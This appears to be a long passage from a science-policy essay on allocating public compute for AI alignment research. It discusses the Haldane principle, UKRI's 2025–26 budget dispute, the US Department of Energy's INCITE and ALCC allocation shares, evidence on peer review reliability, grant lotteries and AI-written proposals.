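Common standards don't require a director either. A funder could let peers choose every project and still require the winners to report results on one shared model, much as Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to attach conditions to large awards. Too much uniformity has a drawback, though, because if everyone studies the same model, the field may learn a lot about quirks specific to that model.

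### What a director has to know

These arguments assume that a director can tell which work deserves the compute. Polanyi thought nobody could, and in a passage that Fehér quotes, he argued that even a committee of eminent scientists could foresee only routine extensions of what they already knew. In the example where spreading compute thinly gives an 18% chance of success, concentrating it does better only if the director picks an agenda with a higher chance than that.

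Weinberg's own forecasts give reason for caution. He believed that, with a tenth of the effort then going into manned space flight, engineers could develop reactors within ten or fifteen years that would supply energy for millions of years. More than sixty years later, such reactors produce a tiny part of the world's electricity, though it is debatable whether governments ever made the right effort. Weinberg, who ran a nuclear laboratory, also gave nuclear energy high marks, just as Weisskopf, who ran a particle physics laboratory, defended particle physics.

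Defenders of direction can answer that the director's task is easier than forecasting discoveries. The director has to know which questions must be answered before a powerful system is safe to release, which depends on what the system could do and how people will use it. A director can be confident that developers need a way to detect deception in a model without knowing which method will provide it. Bromley recommended something similar when he urged governments to settle their criteria before their priorities, because criteria last longer. American astronomers had ranked their projects in a queue and then become reluctant to reorder it after new discoveries. A compute strategy that lists questions should need less revision after a surprise than one that lists research agendas.

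A director can also start by giving ten agendas small awards, then move compute towards those that do well. This is probably the best reply to Polanyi, since the director only has to recognise progress after it has happened. But the need for a minimum scale, which made concentrating compute attractive, is a problem here. If an agenda needs a large model to show any results, a small trial will make it look like a failure even if it isn't, and the director will still have to guess whether it deserves more compute.

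## Dividing the decision between government and experts

Weinberg's criteria suggest a compromise in which one group judges a field's quality and another judges its value to society. Ministers would decide how much compute to buy and roughly what it is for, and experts would choose the projects.

Alignment researchers would have a conflict of interest in deciding how much of a public supercomputer should go to alignment. A minister can weigh alignment against climate models and drug design, and answers to the voters who paid for the machine, but probably can't tell whether an experiment on deception in language models has a proper control. In Britain, leaving the division between fields to government and the choice of projects to experts is called the Haldane principle. It is less than a century old, although its defenders often say otherwise, and it protects less than many researchers assume.

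### What Haldane recommended in 1918

In 1918 the British politician Richard Haldane chaired a committee on the organisation of government departments. It concluded that a department should run the research it needs for its own work, but that research of general use should come under a minister with no departmental interest in the results.

LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019) traces Haldane's model to the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which the government had set up in 1915. He recommended a similar structure for medical research. He expected research councils to exist alongside departments' own research, with each doing different work under different control.

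Haldane therefore divided research by its purpose, which is different from letting ministers set budgets and scientists choose projects. His scheme would suit some alignment work well. A government body that has to advise on whether a new model is dangerous needs compute at short notice and must decide for itself what to test. Research into why models deceive people is useful to everyone, so a research council could allocate the compute for it. With two pools of compute, nobody would have to rank an urgent safety test against a three-year study.

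### How the principle got its name

In *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, the historian David Edgerton reports that he searched Hansard (the record of Parliament), *Nature* and a large archive of academic journals and found no Haldane principle of science funding in 1962 or earlier. In 1962 the head of Haldane's model department published a very full account of the department without mentioning any such principle. Edgerton credits Lord Hailsham, the Conservative minister in charge of the research councils, with inventing the principle in 1963.

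At first politicians disagreed about what the principle was. In February 1964 the Labour MP Austen Albu mocked the Conservatives for discovering that all research in support of government policy must happen in independent establishments. Later that year Hailsham used the principle to attack Labour's new Ministry of Technology. His version required independent councils of "industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons", so scientists would have shared control with businesspeople. Edgerton thinks the campaign for freedom in science, in which Polanyi was a leading figure, greatly influenced Hailsham, so the principle may owe more to Polanyi than to Haldane.

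Edgerton also noticed that people appeal to the principle mostly when someone is challenging it. In 2009 John Denham, the minister responsible for universities, restated it by saying that researchers determine detailed priorities, the government sets the overarching strategy, and the research councils guard the independence of science. Edgerton replied that "Madame Ceaucescu", the wife of Romania's dictator, who had a large say in that country's science, would have accepted the first part. A dictatorship can safely let scientists settle the details if it controls the larger decisions.

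The rule may still be a good one. Edgerton himself treats the link to Haldane as irrelevant and asks whether the principles are good. But his history undermines the argument that the division must work because Britain has relied on it since 1918. Most British research, including wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb, took place outside the research councils. Edgerton (2018), in *Haldane principle’s centenary is a good time to bury its myth*, argues that academic freedom needs a stronger defence than an invented tradition.

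### Rothschild's customers and contractors

In 1971 Lord Rothschild, a biologist who had run research at Shell and then headed the government's policy unit, proposed a much stricter division. He thought applied research should have a customer, normally a government department, which would say what it wanted and pay for it. The contractor, a research organisation, would do the work if it could. Basic research would stay with the research councils. He also wanted contractors to receive a surcharge, averaging about 10%, for general research beyond the customer's order.

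Many scientists were furious, objecting that departments did not know enough to commission research and that nobody could draw a clean line between basic and applied work. A separate report by the chemist Frederick Dainton, which the government published alongside Rothschild's, defended the councils' control. The government mostly sided with Rothschild and moved part of the agricultural, medical and environmental councils' budgets to departments, in what Edgerton calls the Rothschild reforms of 1972.

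In medicine the change lasted about a decade. The health department struggled to work out what biomedical research to commission, and in 1981 the money went back to the Medical Research Council. A customer has to understand a subject well enough to know what research to ask for. In alignment, a government team that tests new models could probably commission a check on whether a known safeguard survives further training, but would find it much harder to commission a theory of how models acquire aims.

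### What the law protects

Parliament wrote the Haldane principle into law only in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which also created UKRI. Section 103 defines it as the idea that it is best to evaluate the quality and likely impact of individual research proposals, for example by peer review, before deciding on them. This definition was added during the bill's passage, as Weir noted for the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), an advocacy group.

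This wording covers less than politicians' versions of the principle do. It applies only to individual proposals, so ministers remain free to set the total budget, favour one field over another and announce themes. Under it, an evaluation should come before the decision, but it doesn't specify who should decide, so a minister who read the reviews and then picked the winners would arguably satisfy it. Peer review is just an example of an evaluation, so a programme manager's careful assessment might count too.

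The duty is also mild. The minister "must have regard to" the principle, which in law generally means taking it seriously but being able to depart from it for good reason. The duty applies only when the minister makes a grant to UKRI, sets the grant's conditions or formally directs UKRI on funding, in connection with the research councils' work. The minister must also consider UKRI's advice and keep a reasonable balance between the councils and Research England, the part of UKRI that gives block grants to English universities.

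In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Sir Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, said that under the Act such decisions "should not be taken by Ministers; they should be taken by experts". That may describe how UKRI works, but it goes further than section 103.

He also explained that, for the larger sums, the research councils recommend budgets to UKRI's executive. The executive then makes a recommendation to UKRI's board, which advises the minister. Once the minister and the Treasury approve the budgets, UKRI decides how to spend each council's share. Experts therefore advise on how money is divided between fields, but ministers make the final decision.

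The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which set up ARIA, contains no Haldane principle and does not require peer review. It lets ARIA give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, which reviewers might mark down. Ministers provide the money and can give directions on grounds of national security, but they have little power over what ARIA studies. They cannot dissolve it until ten years after the Act passed. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have fewer ways to find out why it backed one project over another.

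Under a law like ARIA's, ministers would buy the GPUs and the agency would choose both the research agendas and the projects. Section 103, by contrast, leaves ministers free to choose the agendas.

### The dispute over UKRI's budget

Researchers discovered how much that freedom mattered in December 2025, when UKRI set out how it would divide £38.6 billion over four years. It had previously given each research council an overall settlement. Now it divided most of the money by purpose, into what it called buckets. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives these figures:

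| Purpose | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £3,653m | £3,638m | £14.5bn |
| Government and societal priorities | £1,924m | £2,176m | £8.3bn |
| Innovative companies | £1,638m | £1,945m | £7.4bn |
| Shared skills, facilities and infrastructure | £2,004m | £2,227m | £8.4bn |

Funding for government priorities rises by 13% between the first year and the last, and funding for companies by 19%, while funding for curiosity-driven research stays flat in cash. If prices rise by 2% a year, that is a real-terms fall of about 6%. Part of the shift comes from UKRI moving some existing grants into other buckets. CaSE said it was unclear how much was an actual cut, and UKRI said the new figures could not be compared directly with old budgets.

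Chapman told MPs in February 2026 that the broad split had not changed: about half for curiosity-driven research and a quarter each for priorities and companies. Without the fourth bucket, the published figures give 48%, 28% and 24%, which roughly fits. But "curiosity-driven" covers several ways of choosing research. About £8.9 billion of that bucket is block grants, which universities spend as they see fit. Only £3.3 billion, or about 9% of UKRI's whole budget, is for applicant-led research, in which researchers propose their own questions and compete for funding. Peer reviewers will also judge proposals in the other buckets, but mostly on subjects someone else has chosen.

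AI is one of the fields that gain, with its annual funding within the priorities bucket rising from £143 million to £397 million. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* (2026) describes a single targeted programme for fields like AI that interest several councils. The budget line doesn't specify whether the money will go to alignment research or to other work, such as AI for manufacturing.

The angriest dispute was over physics. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics and runs large national facilities. According to *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?* (Rathbone, 2026), it had to save £162 million by 2029–30 and asked project leaders to model cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%. Chapman attributed the savings to energy costs and exchange rates, and said they were unrelated to the buckets. Rathbone, CaSE's deputy director,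 answered that UKRI could have covered the rising costs from elsewhere, so keeping the budget flat was also a strategic choice.

By July UKRI had partly done that. The other councils agreed to defer projects, which freed an extra £135 million over three years, and Chapman told the Science and Technology Committee that discovery research in the three physics fields would shrink by 2.7% over four years. That is far less than 60%, but STFC still decided to stop funding e-MERLIN, a network of radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank near Manchester, when its current agreement ends in March 2028. In Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026), a government spokesperson called this the result of "an evidence-based prioritisation process".

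In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised Parliament that the government would find a way to save Jodrell Bank. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*, pointed out that if STFC had to find the £2.8 million for e-MERLIN within the same budget, it would have to cut other work, perhaps equally good science at less famous sites. A month later the University of Manchester was still looking for other money, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

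Section 103 probably doesn't apply to Burnham's promise, because a telescope network is a facility, not an individual research proposal. A supercomputer is also a facility. Ministers can decide whether to build one, keep it running or rescue it without breaching the Haldane principle, and these decisions determine how much compute reviewers can allocate.

The argument continued in November, when physicists and astronomers warned of a "spiral of decline" in universities (Times Higher Education, *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’ attitude ‘damaging system’*, 2026). UKRI's figures may change again, because the October Budget cut departments' capital spending, which includes research, by a further 1% a year from 2027–28 (Coe, *The Budget*, 2026). The Conservatives, now in opposition, want tighter rules on which projects UKRI funds. The headline *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research,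 Tories say* (2026) sums up their view of the law. They may be right if they exclude whole subjects, but a ban on named projects would be harder to reconcile with section 103. Not long ago, a study of whether a chatbot might deceive its trainers would have sounded bizarre to most politicians.

### Compute awards that carry no money

Since some British awards of GPU-hours come without money, it is not obvious that the Haldane principle covers them.

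The definition in section 103 refers to "individual research proposals" and mentions neither money nor compute, so it seems to cover a request for 100,000 GPU-hours to study deception in language models, which is a research proposal in any ordinary sense. But the minister's duty arises only when the minister funds or directs UKRI. The duty would apply if a minister made UKRI's grant conditional on a particular team getting those hours, but not if the department controlled the hours and gave them to the team itself. Nor would it apply to reserved capacity (a share of a computer set aside for one body to allocate) if that body is outside UKRI. Courts do not seem to have considered any of these questions.

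In its accounts, UKRI treats large-scale compute as the government's decision. The £750 million for the national supercomputing service at Edinburgh comes from the priorities bucket. A government can buy a computer for strategic reasons and still let reviewers allocate time on it. But researchers who want experts to choose the projects should get that written into the compute programme's rules, because the Act gives them little to rely on.

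### Dividing a supercomputer by share

Another compromise gives each method its own share of the computer. The US Department of Energy does this with its largest research machines, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In recent years it has usually divided them as follows:

| Route | Share of time | Who chooses | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
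| INCITE | 60% | Managers of the two computing centres, after outside peer review | Scientific merit and need for a very large machine |
| ALCC | 20% | Department officials, after peer review | Fit with the department's mission |
| Director's discretion | 20% | The director and staff of each centre | Preparation for larger bids, and urgent or strategic work |

INCITE, the Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment programme, is open to researchers in any field and runs one call for proposals a year. Panels of outside scientists judge each proposal's merit, while staff at the computing centres check whether its software can use thousands of processors efficiently. The managers then combine the two assessments and award computing time for one to three years. The call usually opens in spring and the computing time becomes available in January, so a team can wait nine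 months.

Proposals to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's computing research office, also go through peer review and a technical check, but department officials make the final choice. They can favor work that serves the department's aims, such as energy research or responses to emergencies. Awards last a year. The directors' share is the fastest route because researchers can apply at any time. Many use it to test their software before applying to INCITE.

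ALCC used to have 30% and the directors 10%. Officials then gave some of their share to the directors, who run the machines, and the peer-reviewed share stayed the same.

Dividing a computer by time also partly avoids spreading compute too thinly. A 20% share can mean the whole machine for 73 days a year, so even the smallest share can support a very large experiment if the operator is willing to clear the queue for it.

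No published comparison seems to settle which route produces the best research per hour of computer time. Such a comparison would be hard to make because a successful INCITE project may have started with a discretionary award, and ALCC projects may produce results that matter more to the department than to journal editors. A fair test could compare proposals that narrowly won an INCITE award with those that narrowly missed one and then got time through ALCC. The American system shows that the methods can share a computer, but until someone runs such a test, we won't know whether 60% is the right share for peer review.

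The Genesis Mission may strain that balance. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, telling the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific AI models and running AI agents. The department also had to identify at least 20 national challenges for the platform to work on. The order's priority areas include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, but not alignment.

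The order did not set new percentages for INCITE or ALCC, but it could still reduce the weight of peer review, because a fixed share protects researchers only on the machines it covers. If the department added a computer ten times as powerful as its existing ones combined and used it entirely for the mission, INCITE would still have 60% of the old machines. Its share of the department's total compute, however, would fall to about 5%. A rule meant to protect peer-reviewed research would have to apply to all the compute, including machines the government has not yet bought.

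### Who sets the themes

Critics of all these compromises object that whoever sets the themes has already made the larger choice. Reviewers can still pick the best proposals in each programme, but they can't move money to a better programme. Richard Jones, an emeritus professor at the University of Manchester, makes a similar complaint about UKRI in Times Higher Education's *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*, calling the buckets "a much more hands-on, state-led approach to funding research".

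A poor choice of theme can outweigh good project selection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose reviewers can find projects twice as valuable as the average for their theme, but the minister has chosen a theme whose average project is worth only a fifth as much as the average project in the best theme. The reviewers' picks will then be worth two-fifths as much as the average project in the best theme, so the funder would have done better to choose that theme and select projects by lottery.

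The usual reply is that someone always makes the larger choice. Under pure peer review, that choice depends on who applies and who sits on the panels, and nobody has to answer for the result. Voters can at least hold a minister responsible. This is a good reply if people can find out what the minister decided, but the UKRI dispute suggests they may not be able to. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, repeatedly asked Chapman who had decided that physics should absorb its own rising costs. Chapman replied that the government sets the council's budget and UKRI makes the decisions within it, which split the blame between them.

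The objection is weaker for broader themes. If a minister reserves compute for "alignment", reviewers can still choose between interpretability, theory and training experiments. If the theme is "interpretability of language models", the minister has chosen the research agenda, a choice on which experts in the field disagree.

But setting broad themes doesn't determine how to divide compute between the research agendas within each theme. The Haldane principle doesn't cover this either, since it only leaves the total to ministers and the choice of projects to reviewers. UKRI fills this gap by putting a senior executive in charge of each of its targeted programmes. Chapman also told the Science and Technology Committee that UKRI might commission more research through programmes with a tighter scope, perhaps with "fewer but larger" awards in some areas. This is close to mission direction, regardless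 of what reviewers do at the end of the process.

Leaving a share of compute open to any topic gives some protection against a bad choice of themes. An alignment researcher whose work fits none of the Genesis Mission's challenges can still apply to INCITE, but only with a project that needs one of the world's largest computers.

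## How well peer reviewers pick successful research

Section 103 and the INCITE programme both rely on expert reviewers to tell good projects from bad ones. For more than forty years, researchers have been testing whether reviewers can do this, mostly on grant proposals and conference papers, but nobody seems to have tested it on awards of compute.

The tests measure whether reviewers agree with each other, whether their scores predict results, and whether they mark down new ideas. Reviewers who do well on one test may still do badly on another. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees that judged papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

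### Whether reviewers agree

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported an experiment on 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and sent each one to about four new reviewers. The new scores would have reversed the NSF's decision in a quarter of cases, whereas tossing a coin would have reversed it in half. The researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and its author, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

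Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was an exaggeration. The average scores from the two sets of reviewers correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Counting "reversals" made this respectable result look like a lottery, because a small change in score could move a proposal near the middle of the ranking across the funding cutoff. The count also ignored reviewers' comments, which NSF officials read. Harnad added that using more reviewers would raise the correlation, and that competent scientists sometimes disagree for good reasons.

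Later results from medicine were much worse. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the proposed research.

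Discussion did not make review panels agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of each panel had reached a shared view that was unrelated to the views of other panels, so a panel's unanimity is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than it seems.

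These reviewers did have an unusually hard task, because they had to tell good proposals from excellent ones, with no bad ones to reject. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some immediately and others after revision.

The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired its programme in 2014, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

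*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. A different committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers, so growth had not made review noticeably worse.

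But the results got worse as the bar rose. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer papers or more:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Same figure for random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special notice | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual choices, minus borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
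| Actual choices | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual choices, plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

For their top selections, the committees named 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. They may have agreed on so few partly because they chose these papers for broad interest as well as quality. Still, a funder that makes a few very large compute awards is choosing from roughly this top range, where the committees agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

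Reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer grant applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and greater expertise made no difference. Some of this gap is due to chance, because if most applications fall below the cutoff, even two reviewers who score at random will agree on more failures than successes.

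Reviewers agree more in some programmes than in others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union fellowship programme, found high agreement among reviewers, perhaps partly because most proposals were strong and scored well. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was between 0.50 and 0.65, below a common standard of 0.75 for good reliability.

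Earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues summarise put the reliability of a single reviewer at only 0.17 to 0.37. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the noise, but reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application. The alignment field can't supply that many, given how few reviewers Alignment Journal had found for its first papers.

Training reviewers would probably not help much either. Only 3% of the disagreement in Norway came from some reviewers consistently scoring further from their colleagues than others did. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application. Reviewers picked for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

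None of this shows that a single decision-maker would do better. A director who reads proposals alone probably has about as much noise in their judgement as any one reviewer, but the noise is harder to see because nobody else is scoring the same proposals.

### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the best evidence in favour of peer review in 2015, in *Big names or big ideas*. They examined 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score showing how its panel had ranked it against other applications, with lower scores being better. Li and Agha counted the papers, citations and patents from each grant.

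They compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicant's past publications, previous grants, experience and institution. Grants that scored about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs. The patents are useful evidence because they do not depend on academic admiration as citations do.

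Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Many of the grants had scores worse than 20, which the NIH now rarely funds, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations.

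They also found that, given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the score would correctly identify the more cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Citations vary so much that a score can explain 1% of the variation and still shift the average a good deal. In Fang and colleagues' own figures, grants that scored ten points worse had about 96 fewer citations on average, and the median grant had 128. Some of that difference may come from changes over time, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But a funder that makes thousands of awards could gain a lot from a small advantage on each one, while a compute programme that makes thirty a year would struggle to notice it.

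A more serious limit of both analyses is that they cover only funded projects, which leaves out most of what reviewers do. Excluding rejected proposals is reasonable, because those projects often never happen or happen on a smaller scale, so comparing them with funded ones would mostly measure the effect of the money.

Suppose reviewers reject 80 of 100 proposals, and nearly all 80 would have failed. The scores of the remaining 20 might not predict which succeed, even though the reviewers did an excellent job. Fang and colleagues narrowed the range of scores further, which makes a weak relationship more likely. The 80 might also include the best idea of the year, and a study of funded grants would miss it. Li and Agha thought such losses unlikely because, among funded grants, better scores went with more highly cited papers. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes the pattern also holds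 for rejected proposals.

Conference papers partly avoid the problem because a rejected paper already exists and its authors can publish it elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that those with better scores later received more citations. Among 414 accepted papers, scores and citations were not significantly correlated (the correlation was 0.05). They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

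Studies of how well reviewers predict citations apply only loosely to alignment. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper useful, and reviewers belong to the community that does the citing. If they can barely predict what their own colleagues will cite, they may do no better at predicting which projects will make an AI system safer, which could take years to become clear.

### Whether reviewers penalise new ideas

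Testing whether reviewers dislike novelty is hard because novel proposals may be worse on average and funders usually choose reviewers to suit each proposal. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at an American medical school and avoided the second problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. They recruited 142 reviewers from inside and outside the field of hormone-related disease, and each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

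Proposals with a little novelty got higher scores, but the most novel ones got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel ideas were less likely to work, because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same. The low scores may be fair estimates of their chances of success. The funder still has to decide how many proposals that will probably fail it wants to support, which a panel doesn't do when it ranks each proposal separately.

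Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The evidence for this effect is much stronger because evaluators were assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws in work they know well. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its rank would have moved by more than 30 places on average.

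If interpretability researchers behave like these medical researchers, they will judge interpretability proposals more harshly than theory proposals they only partly understand. That would run against the common fear that the camp with the most reviewers will favour its own agenda. But alignment researchers disagree more sharply about what counts as progress than most medical researchers do, so loyalty to a camp could outweigh this effect. Either way, a single ranking that mixes agendas partly reflects which reviewer read which proposal. A funder could reduce this problem by ranking each agenda's proposals separately, but would then have to decide how much compute each agenda gets.

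### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can screen out weak proposals but can't reliably rank strong ones, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and a random draw picks the winners from those. Fang and colleagues similarly suggested that the NIH identify the top 20% of applications, then choose among them at random or according to the programme's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one of its grant schemes.

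The British Academy, which funds humanities and social sciences in Britain, has run one of the longer lottery trials. It began in 2022 with the Academy's Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000. The scheme had far more applicants than it could fund, and the Academy wanted to save assessors' time and reduce unconscious bias. In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%, according to its announcement.

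Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that after four rounds of the British Academy's trial of awarding grants by lottery, many more researchers from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. Rejected applicants also seemed to accept the result more easily. According to the Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025), applicants and winners also came from a wider range of institutions, and the trial will continue until 2028.

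These results show who applies and who wins, but not yet how the lottery affects the quality of the research. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the lottery's effects from those of other changes over the same years. The grants are also very small. A draw for a million GPU-hours would matter more than one for £10,000, because it could decide whether a research agenda gets its only large experiment that year.

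Fang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many good projects a funder would lose by using a lottery. Suppose a funder could support only half of the NIH grants in their sample. Picking by score would fund 58% of the more cited half, and picking at random would fund 50%. The funder would lose a few good projects but save whatever time reviewers now spend arguing over fine distinctions. It would still have to pay for the screening, and a screening panel that dislikes unusual ideas could keep them out of the draw.

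The best argument for a lottery in a new field may be that the funder would learn from it. If reviewers score every proposal that passes the screen, but the funder ignores the scores in the draw, all of those proposals have the same chance of getting compute. A few years later, the funder can check whether the projects with higher scores did better. It can also compare winners with losers to see what difference the compute made. Researchers can't answer either question properly from the NIH records, because the NIH mostly funded proposals in order of score.

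### The strain of AI-written submissions

Peer review also depends on reviewers having few enough proposals to read. Writing a convincing proposal used to take weeks, which discouraged people with little to say, but AI has made it much quicker.

Submissions have recently risen most sharply in computer science. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and they exceeded that despite limiting each author to five papers. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would handle about 17 papers even if only one member handled each paper. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

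The STOC organisers worry that authors can now use AI to make progress on an open problem without understanding it. They therefore ask for a video in which an author explains the work, publish every submission with its authors' names, and let reviewers use AI to help check the papers. They call the new rules experiments.

Grant funders have seen similar growth, though its causes are less clear. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). With at most 373 grants available, the success rate will fall from 8.8% to about 4.8%. But the ERC also raised its eligibility limit from seven to ten years after the doctorate, and the German commentary *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026) calls AI's share of the increase an open question.

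UKRI changed how it assesses grants in September 2026, partly in response to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that tight budgets have also increased the number of applications, because researchers and universities are under more pressure to win the remaining grants. More applications for the same number of awards lower the acceptance rate, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that the choice of winners then becomes more arbitrary.

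AI may also make proposals more alike. *AI Helps Prepare Grant Applications* (Kovalenko, 2026), a Ukrainian article, summarises a study of about 6,000 applications to the NSF and NIH and 131,000 successful ones. Proposals with more AI-generated text differed less from work that had already won funding. The cause could be the AI or the kind of researcher who relies on it. Either way, a funder that uses an open call to find unexpected ideas may get fewer than the number of applications suggests.

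Funders are tempted to use AI to read the proposals as well. In a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half of the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After complaints, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to reassess them all, Times Higher Education reported ten days later in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

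In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) compared AI scores with the original human scores for 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with each other. The gap was much larger for members of the final panels, whose scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with each other. Yusuf suggests using AI to flag the weakest proposals or to replace one of several reviewers.

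This test used small open models, far behind the best now available, so stronger models might match human scores more closely. But human scores are noisy, so matching them is a modest achievement. A funder would also want to know whether AI picks projects that succeed, and would have the same difficulty finding out as Li and Agha did.

A lottery gives little protection against mass applications. If AI lets one team write ten proposals that are just good enough to pass the screen, that team gets ten chances in the draw. A compute programme that used a lottery would need a limit on entries, like STOC's, and some check that applicants understand what they propose.

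### Reviewing requests for compute

Compute requests are often easier to judge than grant proposals. Reviewers may have to decide whether the code will run on the machine and whether the team has asked for a sensible number of GPU-hours. INCITE already has separate staff for this.

Reviewers can get quick feedback on their estimates of how much compute a project needs, but not on their predictions that a line of research will make AI safer. Suppose a team asks for 80,000 GPU-hours to train 40 versions of a model. A reviewer can ask for a short test. If a tenth of one training run takes 200 GPU-hours, a full run should take about 2,000, and 40 runs about 80,000. Two competent engineers should reach almost the same figure, and the funder will know within weeks whether they were right.

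This is an inference, because none of the experiments on agreement measured judgements of compute needs separately. Estimates will also be less reliable for exploratory work, where the first results change the plan. But a small trial allocation can reveal a bad estimate before much compute is used. It is also a good defence against AI-written proposals, since a team that doesn't understand its own experiment will have trouble running it. AI agents may weaken that defence as they get better at running experiments without help.

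Feasibility alone can't settle the choice, however. If 100 teams have working code and honest estimates but the machine has room for only 20, someone still has to judge which projects matter most, or draw lots. The evidence from grants and conferences applies fully to that judgment.

Relying heavily on feasibility also favours established work. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two researchers. One wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers, and has no dataset or agreed measures. The other studies a popular English-language system and has both. A panel could fairly call the second project more feasible. But if panels always favour the more feasible project, the smaller language will stay neglected because it was neglected before.

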